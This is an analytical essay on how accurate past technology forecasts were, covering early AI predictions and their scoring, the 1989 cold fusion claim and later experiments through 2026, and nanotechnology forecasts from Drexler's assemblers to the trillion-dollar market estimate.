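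| Time until adult-human-level machines | Respondents | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 27% |
| 50 years | 20 | 59% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 100% |

About a quarter expected such machines within 20 years and about three fifths within 50. Minsky's "within a generation" was therefore a minority opinion, and nobody in the poll thought five years was enough. The most popular answer, more than 50 years, was probably right, since few people would say that computers had reached adult human intelligence by 2022, but a majority of the field was too optimistic.

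The poll came after the translation report and the attack on neural networks, so opinion may have been more hopeful in 1960. Michie doesn't seem to have asked people how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so for more than thirty years the public record of AI forecasts consisted of what individuals chose to publish.

### Expert systems and the second boom

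During the 1970s many researchers turned from general intelligence to expert systems. These programs store what specialists know about one narrow subject, usually as a long list of if-then rules, and apply the rules to new cases. A medical system, for example, might contain a rule that if a patient has certain symptoms and test results, a particular infection is likely. Programmers obtained the rules by interviewing specialists.

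The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year with them. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

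In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers that would reason by formal logic, run many processors at once and eventually converse in ordinary language. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Japan spent more than $400 million on the project. By 1992 its engineers had built working parallel computers, but they had missed many of the original goals, and Japanese manufacturers had little use for the machines.

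Lisp machines were expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The market for them collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose workstations began to run Lisp about as well. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics, the largest manufacturer, followed in 1993.

Expert systems worked, and some saved a lot of money, but their promoters overestimated how widely they would spread. Muehlhauser argues that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable programs for narrow tasks, and he found only three forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992. A 1982 article in *Fortune* did open by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but it then described how hard researchers found even simple tasks. If Muehlhauser is right, the second boom shows that people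 overestimated a market, and it is much weaker evidence about claims that a technology will define an era. The Fifth Generation project fits his account less well because its ambitions were more general.

Several researchers warned that the boom would end badly. Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that he feared "romantic expectations" would lead to great disappointment, as they had before. He said researchers in the first boom had struggled to get funding and had made ever larger claims to attract it, which would make some of their optimism salesmanship.

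In 1984 senior researchers held a panel discussion about the danger. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and urged them to prevent an "AI Winter", a term he coined. The same year Minsky and Roger Schank, a specialist in language understanding, argued in *Fortune* that expert systems largely used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They said real advances would have to wait for new breakthroughs.

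Minsky had been far more hopeful in 1967, so experience seems to have improved his judgement. He and Schank may also have had a personal interest, since expert systems competed with other AI research for money and attention. But they were right, and they gave their warning about three years before the crash. The people who had lived through the first boom were more cautious about the second than the companies and investors who had not.

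### Armstrong and Sotala's analysis

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures. This didn't surprise them, because people who predict human-level AI get no feedback for decades. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters choose a date just before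 their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. An AI researcher who built a model or gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Several forecasters, including Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and observed that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

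Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. One group was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who were trying to build machines with human-like general ability. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses the same groups in a version of the data cut from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates and survey results. The last column of the table shows the predictions in that version made since 2000.

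| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The people working most directly on general intelligence were more optimistic than other AI researchers, who were more optimistic than outsiders. This is the opposite of the original finding, but the groups are tiny, with only 13 AGI researchers and six "others" since 2000. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that self-selection could produce such a gap even if everyone's errors were random, because the people who erred towards optimism would be the ones who entered the field. The gap could also mean that AGI researchers knew more. None of the median dates has arrived, but progress in the 2020s has made 2101 look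 too late.

Armstrong's revised figures still show a tendency to predict human-level AI about twenty years ahead, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years after they were made. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the predicted wait should have shortened as the decades passed, but in AI Impacts' data it hardly changed with the year of the prediction. This test is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

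The founders were more optimistic than their successors. All six predictions from before 1980 gave timelines shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts also found that median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people. Michie's poll shows a difference in the same direction. Both results suggest that a field's published predictions make it look more optimistic than it is.

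### Scoring the four predictions

The ten-year deadline for Simon and Newell's four predictions passed at the end of 1967, with none clearly fulfilled. Thirty years later, Sullivan (1997) scored the predictions on an internet mailing list in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Events since then have settled one more.

| Prediction | Year fulfilled | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | 40 |
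| Important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 beyond dispute | 39 to 69 |
| Music that critics value | No agreed date | Unknown |
| Psychological theories as programs | Partly, from the late 1970s | About 20 |

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The title was not at stake, but few people doubted that Kasparov was the best human player. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that he had been wrong by a factor of four.

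Sullivan's candidate for the theorem was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory, which solved an algebra problem that had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. It is debatable whether that theorem was important enough, but the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026, clearly is. Alpöge wrote the proof in the computer-checkable language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled his code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic. Two weeks later, in six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

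A strict reader could still object that the machines did not "discover" these theorems, because humans had posed all three problems. In the 1957 speech, however, Simon also used the word for finding a proof, as opposed to verifying one. Simon and Newell had also predicted that a computer would do this, whereas a mathematician and a computer proved the Riemann hypothesis together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

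The other two predictions are too vague to score clearly. In 1997 Sullivan knew of no music that qualified, although by Simon's account a judge had already found the ILLIAC's compositions interesting in 1957. Psychology changed slowly, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. As late as 1969 Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran no computer simulations of thought, and most of the younger psychologists in Simon's own department resisted his approach. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and accepting that idea falls well short of writing most theories as programs.

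### Whether being late matters

In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a colleague recalled a different defence: Simon used to say that such predictions were important for science because they galvanised researchers towards a goal. A prediction made to inspire colleagues is partly promotional, and deserves less trust as a forecast.

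A claim that a technology will be historically important need not include a date, so a delay of thirty or nearly sixty years does little to undermine it. A reviewer in 1993, with Symbolics bankrupt and the Fifth Generation project over, would probably have listed AI among the failed claims of historical importance. Few people would do so today. Any count of failed technologies therefore depends on its date, and some technologies now considered failures may only be delayed.

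The problem with this defence is that a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong, so supporters of any disappointing technology can ask for more time. Simon and Newell did give a deadline, and people who relied on it would have made bad decisions. For example, a mathematician who left the profession in 1958 because he expected computers to take over soon would have missed an entire career.

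Simon and Newell's reasons also deserve less credit than the outcome suggests. They expected progress from heuristic programs that imitated human problem-solving. Deep Blue relied heavily on examining enormous numbers of positions, and Claude is a neural network, a kind of program that was not part of their argument. Like others at the time, they also badly underestimated the computing power needed. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung smartphone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. Simon and Newell could not have known from their own work when or how computers would reach these goals.

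A long delay is also poor evidence that something will never happen. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it required a new insight, and they took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. The proof came fourteen years later, after more than a century and a half of attempts.

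## Cold fusion: the 1989 claim and its aftermath

Scientists disagreed about whether cold fusion worked at all. On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion, which powers the sun, normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees.

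Fleischmann and Pons ran an electric current between two electrodes in a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The current split the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the negative electrode, made of palladium, absorbed much of the deuterium. They said that their cells gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

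Chemists had made similar claims before. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report by the US Department of Energy's Energy Research Advisory Board, describes how Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters reported in the 1920s that hydrogen in palladium was turning into helium. They later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

### Why physicists expected neutrons

Physicists had studied the fusion of deuterium for more than forty years and knew what it produces.

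| Products of fusing two deuterium nuclei | Share of reactions | Energy released (million electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | About half | 3.27 |
| Tritium and a proton | About half | 4.03 |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | About 1 in 10 million | 23.85 |

Each fusion reaction releases a fixed amount of energy, so the heat determines how many reactions must have taken place. One watt, about the most that anyone reported, requires more than a trillion reactions a second, and nearly half of them should release a neutron. Neutrons escape from the cell and are much easier to detect than a small amount of heat. Fleischmann and Pons reported neutrons, but a billion times too few to account for the heat they reported.

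Palladium also seemed an unlikely place for fusion. Two deuterium nuclei have to come within about 0.00001 nanometres of each other to fuse. In palladium they stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice the distance in deuterium gas. The panel calculated that even a mass of this gas equal to the sun's would produce only one fusion a year.

Some proponents suggested that the metal absorbed the energy directly as heat, so no radiation escaped. Fusion would still have left helium or tritium behind, and by November 1989 nobody had reported finding helium in the electrodes. The explanation also required the metal to have two separate, unexpected effects: making fusion possible at room temperature and changing what fusion produces.

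### From announcement to rejection

The equipment was simple enough for many laboratories to copy, and scientists around the world started trying within hours. In April the state of Utah committed $5 million to the research, which led to a National Cold Fusion Institute that August.

The first confirmations did not last. On 10 April a group at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, but it withdrew the result within days after discovering that its detector was responding to heat. Charles Martin's group at Texas A&M University announced excess heat the same day, but by November the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel listed the group among those that had found none. Sandia National Laboratories ran copies of the Utah cell for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June summary for the board (1989). Sandia's detectors registered some neutron bursts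 that its scientists identified as false positives, so other laboratories could easily have mistaken similar bursts for real neutrons.

At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, most speakers dismissed the claim. In July, less than four months after the press conference, the panel's draft report called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The full board approved the final version unanimously on 8 November.

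The panel counted the groups that had measured heat. In published or forthcoming papers, five had found an excess and 13 had not. Among unpublished reports, 11 groups had found excess heat or bursts of it in some cells, and 13 had found none. The totals indicate how divided the laboratories were, but the 42 reports varied too much in quality for a count to settle who was right.

Electrolysis uses some of the incoming energy to split the heavy water. In an open cell, the escaping gases carry this energy away, so researchers subtracted it when they calculated excess heat. With voltage V and current I, the expected heat is (V − 1.527) × I watts, and they counted anything above that as excess. At 5 volts and 1 amp, for example, 5 watts go in and about 3.5 should come out as heat. But if a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases another 0.3 watts, which looks like excess heat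 equal to 6% of the input power.

Four of the five groups that published excesses reported values between 2% and 30% of the input power, small enough for recombination to be a serious worry. The top of the Utah range, 111%, is harder to explain this way. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, noted that most of the positive results came from open systems. A closed cell avoids this problem because the experimenter deliberately recombines all the gas and counts its heat. Most people who used closed cells found no excess.

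The panel found other weaknesses. It listed no control experiments by the Utah group, such as runs of the same cell with ordinary water. Panel members visited several laboratories but never saw a cell that was said to be producing excess heat at the time. When groups that reported success sent their cells or materials elsewhere, the recipients usually failed to reproduce the effect.

The panel concluded that the evidence did not show that the heat came from a nuclear process or would lead to a useful source of energy, and it recommended against any special funding. It estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on experiments. But the panel was less dismissive than people often remember. It could not explain some sudden bursts of heat, supported modest funding for careful experiments, and said that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim. Proponents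 said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could always attribute a negative result to the wrong conditions.

Four outside scientists reviewed the university's research before Utah's institute closed in June 1991. The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that they saw evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it.

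### The 2004 review

Some researchers kept working on cold fusion, and in late 2003 a group of them asked the Department of Energy to review the evidence again. The department recruited 18 reviewers, of whom nine assessed written evidence by post and nine attended a day of presentations. The researchers who requested the review chose the evidence and the speakers, so the reviewers presumably saw the strongest case available.

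According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), the reviewers were about evenly split on whether the cells produced excess power. They were more doubtful about fusion. Of those who commented, two-thirds thought the evidence for nuclear reactions was inconclusive, one reviewer found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced.

The even split on heat was more favorable to the proponents than cold fusion's reputation would suggest. But most reviewers, including some who accepted the excess power, said that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work, whereas researchers usually learn to make a real effect larger or more reliable. The proponents also presented helium-4 as the missing product of fusion, but they had detected it in only five of 16 cells that reportedly produced heat, at levels close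 to background. Some reviewers suspected contamination from the air, the error Paneth and Peters had made.

No reviewer wanted a dedicated federal programme, though nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (Physics Today, 2005) quotes Michael McKubre, one of the researchers who had asked for the review, as saying that there had been "a huge upswing in interest in funding cold fusion research".

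### Who the insiders were

Fleischmann and Pons were experts in electrochemistry, and many of their early critics were nuclear physicists. Assessing the claim required knowing both how to load palladium with deuterium and measure the heat, which is electrochemistry, and what fusion should produce, which is nuclear physics. Someone who asked only what "the experts" believed in April 1989 would have had to decide which field's experts to rely on.

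The disagreement only roughly followed the boundary between chemistry and physics. About nine of the panel's 23 members held posts in chemistry, and two of them, Allen Bard and Larry Faulkner, had written a standard textbook of electrochemistry. Chemists at MIT and Caltech ran some of the best-known negative experiments. On the other side, the physicist Steven Jones of Brigham Young University claimed to have detected neutrons from similar cells, although at a rate a trillion times too low to produce measurable heat. Texas A&M and Oak Ridge National Laboratory each had groups that reported excess heat and groups that did not. Electrochemical expertise may have made the claim more attractive, but many people who had it were unconvinced.

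Who counts as an insider matters even more for the later years. Most scientists who came to doubt cold fusion went back to other work, so by 2004 the people still researching it were mostly believers. Largely for that reason, a survey of cold fusion researchers that year would have found great confidence.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a profession tends to overrate its own technology. A minority of the relevant scientists made the error, and other specialists, including chemists, corrected it within months. They could do so because laboratories could test the claimed effect in a few weeks. The nuclear forecasters of the 1970s, by contrast, already had working reactors and were predicting how many the world would build by 2000, which they could not test by experiment.

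Cold fusion's supporters did not clearly misjudge how important it would be if it worked, either. The panel agreed with them, writing that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary". Twenty years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) expressed high confidence in a similar conditional claim, that the technology could be disruptive if it produced nuclear energy at room temperature. A person can accept that claim and still think cold fusion has a one in a thousand chance of working. The episode is a reason to wait for replication before believing in a surprising effect, but it is a poor reason to discount forecasts about a technology that already works.

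### Experiments since 2015

In 2015 Google began funding a group to check whether scientists had dismissed cold fusion too early. The group grew to about 30 scientists at several North American institutions, and the work cost about $10 million according to Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research; results still negative*. The group worked quietly and tried to produce reliable new data, not to defend the old claims. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported that the group had found no evidence of the effect.

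This negative result deserves more weight than many of those from 1989, because the group had time and money and was willing to be persuaded. It did not settle the question completely, because proponents say the heat appears only when palladium contains a very high concentration of deuterium. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the work at the University of British Columbia, said in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that such a system is unstable and hard to keep steady long enough to measure reliably. The group thought continued scepticism was justified but wanted more research on those conditions before anyone ruled the effect out.

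Berlinguette's laboratory then turned to an easier question, whether electrochemistry could speed up fusion that was already happening. The team presented its apparatus in *Nature* in 2025, and Berlinguette describes it in *The Thunderbird Reactor*. A high voltage drives deuterium ions from a plasma into one side of a piece of palladium, where some of them hit deuterium already in the metal and fuse. An electrochemical cell pushes more deuterium into the other side. The team counted neutrons, waited for the rate to level off, and then switched on the cell. The rate rose by 15% on average.

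The cell increased fusion by supplying more fuel. According to UBC Chemistry, one volt packed in as much deuterium as about 800 atmospheres of pressure would. The accelerated ions still caused the fusion, as they had in experiments since the 1930s, so the result does not support the claim that electrolysis causes fusion by itself. The reactor also produced far too little power to be a useful source of energy, about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. The researchers said they had not designed it to generate energy.

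In July 2026, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues) reported a stranger result from a similar arrangement, using palladium and titanium foils but much slower ions. Fusion should become drastically rarer as the ions slow down, because nuclei repel each other and slower ones are much less likely to get close enough to fuse. The rate fell as expected until the collision energy reached about 2,000 electronvolts, then stayed roughly constant down to 250, the lowest energy tested. At that energy, the rate was more than 10^18 times what is predicted for bare nuclei.

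Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026) describes this as a quintillionfold increase, a ratio that is so large mainly because the predicted rate is almost zero. Karahadian and colleagues say the rates are not presently relevant to energy production, although the ratio sounds like a breakthrough in energy. Some runs needed 12 to 24 hours at each energy setting to collect enough protons. Even 250 electronvolts is about 10,000 times the typical energy of atoms at room temperature.

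The team also ran the electrochemical cell with the ion beam off, which is closer to what Fleischmann and Pons did, and detected no protons or neutrons above background. The test was sensitive because the background in the proton detector was only about seven counts per thousand hours. However, the cell used a different electrolyte from the 1989 experiments and a foil instead of a rod.

Physicists disagree about what causes the plateau. Karahadian and colleagues suspect that electrons and defects near the damaged surface of the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, found similar plateaus in the same two metals, but they think that each incoming ion leaves a tiny track of very hot metal, in which loose deuterium nuclei meet and fuse. This mechanism would still require an ion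 beam to make the tracks. Their main evidence is the energy of the emitted protons, which indicates that the fusing pairs were almost at rest.

If either explanation is right, metals can affect fusion more than many critics assumed in 1989. The panel had said that nothing known about deuterium in solids suggested that palladium or titanium made fusion more likely. This fairly summarized the evidence at the time, but anyone who took it as proof that metals made no difference was overconfident.

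The two groups also expect different things from the work. Jeremy Munday and Thomas Schenkel led the American experiment after both had taken part in Google's programme. Munday told Physics World (*Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*) that near-term uses might include compact neutron sources. Konrad Czerski, who leads the Polish group, thought the research could eventually lead to a new source of energy.

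## Nanotechnology: forecasts from 1986 to 2015

People have used the word "nanotechnology" for two different programmes. The engineer K. Eric Drexler wanted machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Chemists and materials scientists, who later received most of the funding, study and use structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. Supporters of both predicted a technological revolution, so anyone who says nanotechnology disappointed has to specify whose forecasts they mean.

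### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when he published *Engines of Creation: The Coming Era of Nanotechnology* in 1986. He contrasted "bulk technology", which handles atoms in huge numbers to make anything from flint tools to silicon chips, with "molecular technology", which would handle them individually. He wrote that molecular technology "will change our world in more ways than we can imagine". Marvin Minsky, whose AI forecasts in the 1960s had been too optimistic, wrote the foreword and called Drexler's thinking "technically sound".

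The central idea was the assembler, a device that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that they bonded where its designer wanted. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, usually in a liquid. An assembler would position them mechanically and, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, could also use physical force to supply the energy for a reaction. Assemblers could build more assemblers, so a few could soon become very many.

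Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, wrote that Drexler expected assemblers to bring precise manufacturing of anything without pollution, lives long enough to approach immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. In a passage from his book that Frauenfelder reprinted, Drexler asked what would happen to the global order when assemblers removed the need for most international trade. But he also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

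Drexler also thought that self-copying assemblers posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". In the best-known scenario, "gray goo", they turn everything they touch into copies of themselves. He therefore thought the technology was enormously important, but he was not simply optimistic about it.

According to Baum, Drexler regards assemblers as inevitable. In letters that Baum's magazine published in 2003, Drexler gave no date for assemblers and said they would take an engineering effort in several stages. In an endorsement for the 2007 edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil saw a clear path to the "full realization" of the idea over "the next couple of decades", which means by about 2027.

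### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress to raise annual federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million. The initiative's founding document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative: Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution* (2000), said that nanotechnology could affect people's health, wealth and lives at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined.

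They listed possible breakthroughs, including materials ten times stronger than steel, solar cells with twice the efficiency, and a device the size of a sugar cube that could store the contents of the Library of Congress. They warned that some goals might take 20 years or more. The storage goal, at least, has been met on their terms, since they described it as "multi-terabit" memory and memory cards much smaller than a sugar cube now hold eight terabits or more. The broader claim is harder to judge because they said only that the impact "could" be so large.

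The Initiative's definition covered materials and devices with new properties due to structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which included a lot of existing science. *The BS and the science of nanotechnology*, published in The Conversation, says that materials scientists, colloid chemists and even toxicologists became nanotechnologists "almost overnight" because the new name promised funding. The founding document also described the essence of the field as working "at the molecular level, atom by atom", which resembles Drexler's language. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians believed they were investing in his molecular manufacturing rather than in products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, the Initiative raised money partly on expectations about Drexler's programme, although an outside magazine is weak evidence of what lawmakers believed.

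### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued in a *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, that assemblers were physically impossible. Its subheading included the question of how soon such robots would arrive and the reply "The simple answer is never."

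Smalley had two objections to the assembler. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he thought an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each of them. The fingers would themselves consist of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and the assembler could not release it where the designer wanted.

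Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose existing bonds hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already guide reactions precisely without gripping single atoms.

Smalley agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said that they work in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If Drexler had in mind some other chemistry that was as precise as an enzyme's but didn't need water, Smalley said, it had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

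Drexler answered that his designs contained no enzymes. In his proposed nanofactories, computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactants together in a chosen place and keep other molecules away, preventing most unwanted reactions. He claimed that, with suitable reactants, such a machine could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or build something else. They would develop nanofactories gradually, first making molecular machines that worked in liquids and then using those to build more capable ones.

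In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and he thought only something very like an enzyme could guide them. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably in Drexler's machines.

Smalley's argument about fingers addressed a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His insistence on a liquid, in practice water, was not much better, since chemists carry out many precise reactions without water. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse that part of the case. Drexler had co-founded the institute, so it is not a neutral source, but Smalley's claim does look too strong.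 The short list was a better objection. Drexler answered it with theoretical analysis and computer models. He needed an experiment in which a machine reliably performed a series of different reactions by position alone, but he cited none.

Smalley was also an insider. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in the field. By 2003 he had spent about a decade promoting a national research programme, and MIT Technology Review described him as the director of a new $33 million nanotechnology centre. He believed that the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless but that talk of runaway machines threatened public support for research, and he accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He therefore had a motive to call assemblers impossible, as Drexler had a motive to call them feasible. A survey of "nanotechnology experts" in 2003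 would have combined people with very different expectations.

Drexler ended his open letter with a remark he attributed to Smalley himself, that scientists who say something is possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. The point about underestimating time fits many of the early forecasts about AI. Assemblers are a test of the point about impossibility, but more than twenty years after the letter, it is still unknown whether they are possible.

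### The trillion-dollar forecast

The best-known forecast in the field came from a September 2000 workshop held by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. Mihail Roco, the NSF official who had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the White House, edited the proceedings with William Bainbridge. Roco (2003), in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, restated the forecast that by 2015 products in which nanotechnology played "a key role" would be worth more than $1 trillion a year worldwide and require about two million nanotechnology workers. The forecasters based it on existing industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe.

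A white paper by the consultancy Cientifica, quoted in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, overstated the NSF's forecast for the number of workers, giving it as more than 200 million.

In February 2014 the National Science Foundation (NSF) declared the market forecast fulfilled two years early. Its notice, *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014), cited a survey by the market-research firm Lux Research that put worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products above $1 trillion in 2013. The full notice, which Lab Manager reprinted, gives $339 billion for 2010 and $731 billion for 2012. The NSF and the Initiative's coordination office helped to fund the survey, and the notice listed Roco as the expert for journalists to contact. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the people who made the forecast helped to fund the survey used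 to check it.

The bigger problem is that Lux's total included the whole price of any product that incorporated nanotechnology. Nanowerk gives the example of a Chevrolet Impala, which would count in full because one component contained nanoparticles. Cientifica, which used the same method, described a drug that might cost $100 a dose and contain ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. A million doses would add $100 million to the nanotechnology market, although the manufacturer would have bought only $100,000 of nanomaterial.

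Lux's data for 2005 show how much it matters whether a market estimate counts the full price of goods or only the value nanotechnology added. UPI's *Nano World* (2006) reported the firm's estimate that $30 billion of manufactured goods contained emerging nanotechnology and cost 11% more on average than comparable goods. If the extra price measures what nanotechnology added, its contribution was about $3 billion.

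| What is counted, worldwide in 2005 | Value ($ billion) | Share of the largest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of goods containing emerging nanotechnology | 30 | 100% |
| Extra price over comparable goods | 3 | 10% |
| Nanomaterials alone | 0.4 | 1.4% |

If the same 11% premium applied in 2013, the trillion dollars of products would include about $100 billion of added value. This is a rough guess, because the premium may have changed and manufacturers who use nanotechnology to cut costs may charge no premium.

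The NSF's forecast was also narrower than what Lux measured, because it covered only products in which nanotechnology plays a key role. That includes a memory chip with features a few dozen nanometres wide, but hardly a car with one improved component. The forecast therefore came true by Lux's looser standard, and nobody seems to have tested it by the NSF's own.

Lux's own forecasts were less accurate, even by its own method. According to Nanowerk, the firm expected nanotechnology's total impact to reach roughly $1.5 trillion in 2010, more than four times what it later counted for that year. It had predicted $2.6 trillion for 2014, which would have required revenue to rise about 150% from 2013, after growing less than 50% a year since 2010. The 2008 recession and changes in definition may explain some of the gap. Lux sold these forecasts, and Nanowerk suspected that the large numbers were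 meant mainly to attract attention and help people write business plans and funding applications.

Estimates that used narrower definitions were far lower. The market-research firm BCC Research counted sales of nanomaterials, nanoscale tools and nanodevices, but not the finished products that contained them. PCI Magazine's *Study Forecasts High Growth for Global Nanotechnology Market* (2008) reported BCC's figure of $11.6 billion for 2007 and its forecast of $27 billion for 2013. In a later edition, BCC forecast about $26 billion for 2015, so even this lower forecast slipped by two years. A table from Japan's Cabinet Office lists BCC's $27 billion alongside a Lux forecast of $3.1 trillion for 2015, more than a hundred times as much.

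The low figures can mislead too. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* pointed out that the price of the silicon in computers doesn't measure their importance. Lux made a similar argument in Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers*. It expected sales of basic nanomaterials to reach only $13 billion in 2014, but said the economic effect would come from how manufacturers used them.

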